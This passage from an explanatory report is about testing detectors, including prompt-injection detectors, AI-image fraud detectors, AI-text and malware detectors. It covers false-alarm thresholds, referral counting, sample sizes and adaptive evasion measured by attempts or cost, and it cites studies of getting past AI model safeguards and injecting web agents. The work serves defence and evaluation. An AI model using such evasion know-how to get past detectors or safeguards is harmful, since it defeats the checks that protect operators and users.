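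Correcting the threshold takes little work. When Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored innocent prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold accordingly, false alarms returned almost exactly to 1% in all nine comparisons where they report this. But the stored prompts have to be innocent. When ten of the 1,000 were harmful prompts with very high scores, the detectors caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts afterwards. A 1% limit on false alarms allows ten of the 1,000 prompts to score above the threshold, and the ten that did were the harmful ones.

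### How to count a referral

Many detectors can refer an item to a person instead of passing or blocking it. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, their own prompt-injection detector. On 29 August 2026 they ran it on 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were malicious. One version allowed 1,525 texts, blocked 51 and referred the other 3,424.

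| Counting rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A referral counts as a flag | 94.8% | 11.7% |
| Only a block counts as a flag | 0.8% | 1.5% |

Both rows describe the same run. A reader could conclude from the first row that the detector is good but raises rather many false alarms, and from the second that it does almost nothing. Neither row gives the share of all texts that went to a person, which was 68.5% and would make this version impractical for most operators. A second version added an AI reviewer and blocked 1,543 texts instead of 51, but its figures in the first row would be the same. A test report therefore needs to give the number of items with each result.

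The audit also found that the test texts were easier to classify than they looked. About two-thirds were copies of other texts placed inside one of five fixed wrappers, such as a few lines imitating a tool's output. Four of the wrappers appeared only around malicious texts and the fifth only around innocent ones. A rule based only on the wrapper would have caught 73% of the malicious texts with no false alarms. Most of the unwrapped originals were also in the collection, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could compare the same text in both forms. Wrapping raised the detection rate from 86% to 98% and cut false alarms from 21% to 3%, counting referrals as flags. They recommend that testers always run a crude detector like the wrapper rule, since a high score for it reveals a flaw in the test.

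### A test for one detector

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 photographs of damaged cars and homes each year and wants to detect those made or altered with AI. All the figures in this example are invented.

The insurer sets the threshold before it looks at any fakes. Its staff can handle about 1,000 false alarms a year, so it limits the false-alarm rate to 1%. Jabarian and Imas similarly impose limits from outside, which they call policy caps, to test how well detectors hold up. The insurer scores 5,000 genuine photographs and sets the threshold so that it flags 50 of them. The true false-alarm rate is then probably between 0.7% and 1.3%. With only 200 photographs, it could be from 0.1% to 2.8%.

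The insurer can be confident that a photograph is genuine if an assessor has seen the damage in person. But assessors mostly visit large claims, so the photographs they can confirm are a convenience sample. The insurer should have assessors visit some randomly chosen small claims too. It also decides in advance to count "uncertain" results as flags, because staff will have to look at those photographs.

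Next, it scores the different kinds of fake separately, at the same threshold.

| Kind of fake | Source | Cases | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Pictures straight from image generators | 300 | 285 | 95% |
| Circulating | Fakes that investigators confirmed in past claims | 90 | 61 | 68% |
| Evasive | Altered copies of the 300 generated pictures, made without access to the detector | 300 | 183 | 61% |

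The test includes the original of each altered copy, so the insurer can separate the effect of the alteration from the effect of the subject, as Epoch AI did with imitated and plain texts.

| | Copy caught | Copy missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original caught | 180 | 105 |
| Original missed | 3 | 12 |

The detector missed 117 altered copies, but it had also missed the originals of 12 of them. Alteration hid 105 of the 285 pictures that the detector had caught, or 37%, and exposed three that it had missed. *MGTEVAL* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for testing detectors of AI text, also keeps one threshold for plain and altered texts and counts an evasion only if the detector had classified the original correctly.

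The insurer then has to find out whether the altered copies would still work as fraud. Claims handlers review all 300 without knowing the detector's results and judge that 240 still show believable damage. The detector missed 84 of those 240, a miss rate of 35%, which is the better guide to its performance on photographs that a fraudster would actually send. The share of all alterations that got past the detector and still showed believable damage is 84 of 300, or 28%. If the handlers judged only the copies that the detector missed, the insurer could calculate the 28% but not the 35%.

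People should make this judgment, or at least check it. Tehabsim and colleagues examined 40 AI responses that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, and only three met a stricter test of whether someone could act on them to do harm. The testers should also leave out any alteration that a claimant could not make, as in tests of payment fraud.

For the adaptive attack, testers revise each of the 300 pictures after seeing the detector's response and record how many attempts it takes to get a usable copy past the detector. They succeed with 28% of the pictures on the first attempt, 41% within three attempts, 58% within ten and 70% within thirty. These are success rates per picture, so they belong in a separate column from the detection rates.

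The relevant result depends on how many attempts a fraudster can make. If a claimant can replace a rejected photograph twice, the insurer should look at the result for three attempts. If the detector's maker also offers it on a public website, a fraudster can practise there, and the result for thirty attempts is more relevant. The number of attempts also matters for defences that try to stop people from training a copy of an AI model on its answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that unless the tester states how many queries the attacker may make, the result describes the assumed attacker rather than the defence.

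Testers can measure an attacker's effort in ways other than counting attempts. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (2026) measures how often a system wrongly accepts forged evidence as the attacker controls a larger share of the text. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots the success of AI agents on computer-security tasks against a limit on spending. For the insurer, the money and time a fraudster spends on each picture may be a more useful measure than the number of attempts, if testers can estimate them.

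The results for different kinds of fake can also be checked against each other. If the detector catches 95% of plain generated pictures and 65% of usable altered copies, and a share e of fraudsters send altered ones, it should catch (95 − 30e)% overall. The 68% rate found among past claims would require e to be about 90%. Even if the true rate were about 77%, the highest that a sample of 90 reasonably allows, 60% of fraudsters would have to alter their pictures. More likely, the past fakes include a kind missing from the generated pictures, such as small edits to genuine photographs. The insurer should look at the 29 fakes that the detector missed and add more like them to the test.

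Finally, the insurer keeps half of each kind of fake hidden from the detector's maker, which can use the other half to fix mistakes. Every three months, the insurer replaces the oldest third of the hidden fakes and runs both the old and new versions of the detector on the old and new fakes. If both versions do worse on the new fakes, the fakes have become harder to detect. If the new version does worse on the old fakes, the update has probably damaged the detector. After each update, the insurer has to use recent genuine photographs to reset the threshold, or it won't be able to tell better detection from a higher rate of false alarms.

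### How many cases are enough

In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 plain AI texts. Its true miss rate on such texts could still be about 1%. If a detector misses a share m of cases, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of no misses in n cases is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

A detector that misses 1% of cases has a 5% chance of catching every case in a test of 297, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. For a test of n cases, the miss rate that gives a 5% chance of a perfect result is about 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one case in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 cases and no misses.

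The same rule applies to false alarms. Li and colleagues report how much AI text 26 detectors catch at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but their test has only about 100 human texts. A single false alarm would be a rate of about 1%, so meeting the 0.1% limit means having none in the test, and the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Longformer catches 99% of AI texts at this nominal limit, but it might well need a stricter threshold, and catch less, if it were tested on thousands of human texts.

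Extra cases help less when they resemble one another. If the insurer's 300 pictures come from only three generators, and the detector fails mainly on generators it wasn't trained on, the test gives three chances to find such a failure, not 300. Ten pictures from each of 30 generators would be better. However many unaltered pictures are tested, the results can't put a limit on the miss rate for altered ones.

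### Collecting evasion that has already happened

Testers usually make evasive samples themselves, and may choose methods that real offenders don't use. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to collect malicious software that got past detectors in use. VirusTotal, an online service, scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. The researchers recorded the results for files first submitted between September 2023 and December 2024, then checked them again at least 90 days after submission. Their "challenge set" contains the 6,315 malicious files that no product flagged at first but at least five unrelated products flagged on a rescan a month or more later.

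A tree-based detector trained on files from the first 52 weeks had an AUC and a PR-AUC of 0.997 on an ordinary test set from the last 12 weeks. When the challenge set replaced the ordinary malicious files, the AUC fell to 0.954 and the PR-AUC fell to 0.572. The AUC fell much more for some file types, such as PDF files, where it dropped from 0.988 to 0.780.

The fall in PR-AUC exaggerates the difference, because only 2% of the files in the challenge test were malicious, compared with half in the ordinary test. Joyce and colleagues distrust the AUC for the same reason, but the proportion of malicious files does not affect it. The chance of a random innocent file scoring higher than a random malicious one, which is one minus the AUC, rose from 0.3% to 4.6%.

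The detector caught 94.5% of ordinary malware at a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate. Joyce and colleagues don't report the detection rate on the challenge set at that threshold, so we can't calculate how much the 94.5% figure overstates performance on that set.

The challenge set contains files that evaded detection for a while before being caught, so it leaves out the most successful evasion. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file innocent if no product flagged it when VirusTotal scanned it again. Malware still undetected at that scan would therefore be labelled innocent, and a detector that recognised it would be marked as raising a false alarm. Other malware never reaches VirusTotal. Raff and Kapoor, who work at the security company CrowdStrike, say in *Trouble With Time* (2026) that they know of files that existed for months or years without appearing on any such service.

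A file can also escape detection simply because it is new and no antivirus company has studied it yet, so the challenge files are circulating samples, not necessarily evasive ones. Raff and Kapoor count 4,868 Windows files in the set, of which only 605 first appeared after the detector's training period, so it is not mainly a test of future malware. The other Windows files were probably easier to catch because the detector had learned from other malware of the same months.

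Even with these gaps, the set is useful because the files got past many products at once. Evasion that testers make against one detector may not work against others. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, cite a tool that evaded the detector used to train it 54% of the time, but evaded commercial antivirus products only 2.3% of the time on average. Another tool they cite evaded each of two commercial products more than 92% of the time, so evasion made by testers is not always this narrow.

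Joyce and colleagues expect their collection to go out of date and released the code for building a new one. The insurer could use the same idea by saving photographs that its detector passed but that later turned out to be fake, for instance because a repair shop found no damage.

### Whether worst-case tests can guide a choice

An attacker can probably get past almost any detector on sale, given full knowledge of it and unlimited attempts. One could object that a test under those conditions is useless to a buyer, because if every product has a detection rate near zero, the buyer can't tell which is best and might conclude that a good one isn't worth paying for.

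The *RAID* study provides evidence for the first part of this objection. Attacks that used an image detector's internal workings defeated all seven detectors. Such a failure also doesn't prove an earlier, better result wrong. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests published defences for language models against attackers who know which defence they face. The paper describes this as a harder test than the original ones and its results as "not a correction of the original papers".

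Evaluators can compare detectors by how much effort it takes to get past them. Suppose the insurer tests a second detector, B, alongside the first, A, and both have the same false-alarm rate. The invented figures show the share of fakes for which testers got a usable copy past the detector.

| Attempts allowed | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 36% |
| 3 | 41% | 44% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
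| 30 | 70% | 53% |
| Unlimited, with full knowledge of the detector | 100% | 100% |

The last row gives no reason to prefer A or B. Based on the other rows, A is the better choice for the insurer if claimants get no more than three attempts, and B is better if fraudsters can practise on a copy. A static test corresponds roughly to the first row, so A would have looked better in both situations.

Real systems differ this much too. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found that the cost of getting past the safeguards of leading AI models varied by more than a hundredfold, and that the ranking stayed the same when they estimated cost in other ways. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. *BrowseSafe++* included such attacks in its tests of web agents. The agents differed far more against revised injections than against the original ones, so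 the harder test made it easier to choose an agent.

Results by effort still depend on who does the testing. A more skilled attacker may need three attempts where the insurer's testers needed thirty, and may find a weakness in B that the testers overlooked. The measured effort is therefore an upper limit on what a successful attack requires, and the ranking of the detectors could change as attack methods improve. Attackers also share methods, so after one attacker finds a method in thirty attempts, the next may need only one attempt.

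The more money a buyer would lose to one successful evasion, the further down the table it should look. If a fake photograph costs the insurer a few thousand pounds, the insurer can reasonably choose A on the result for three attempts and accept some losses. An operator whose AI agent can move large sums of money should give more weight to the lower rows, including the last. Both detectors fail in the last row, so that operator would need some protection besides a detector, such as requiring a person to approve each transfer.
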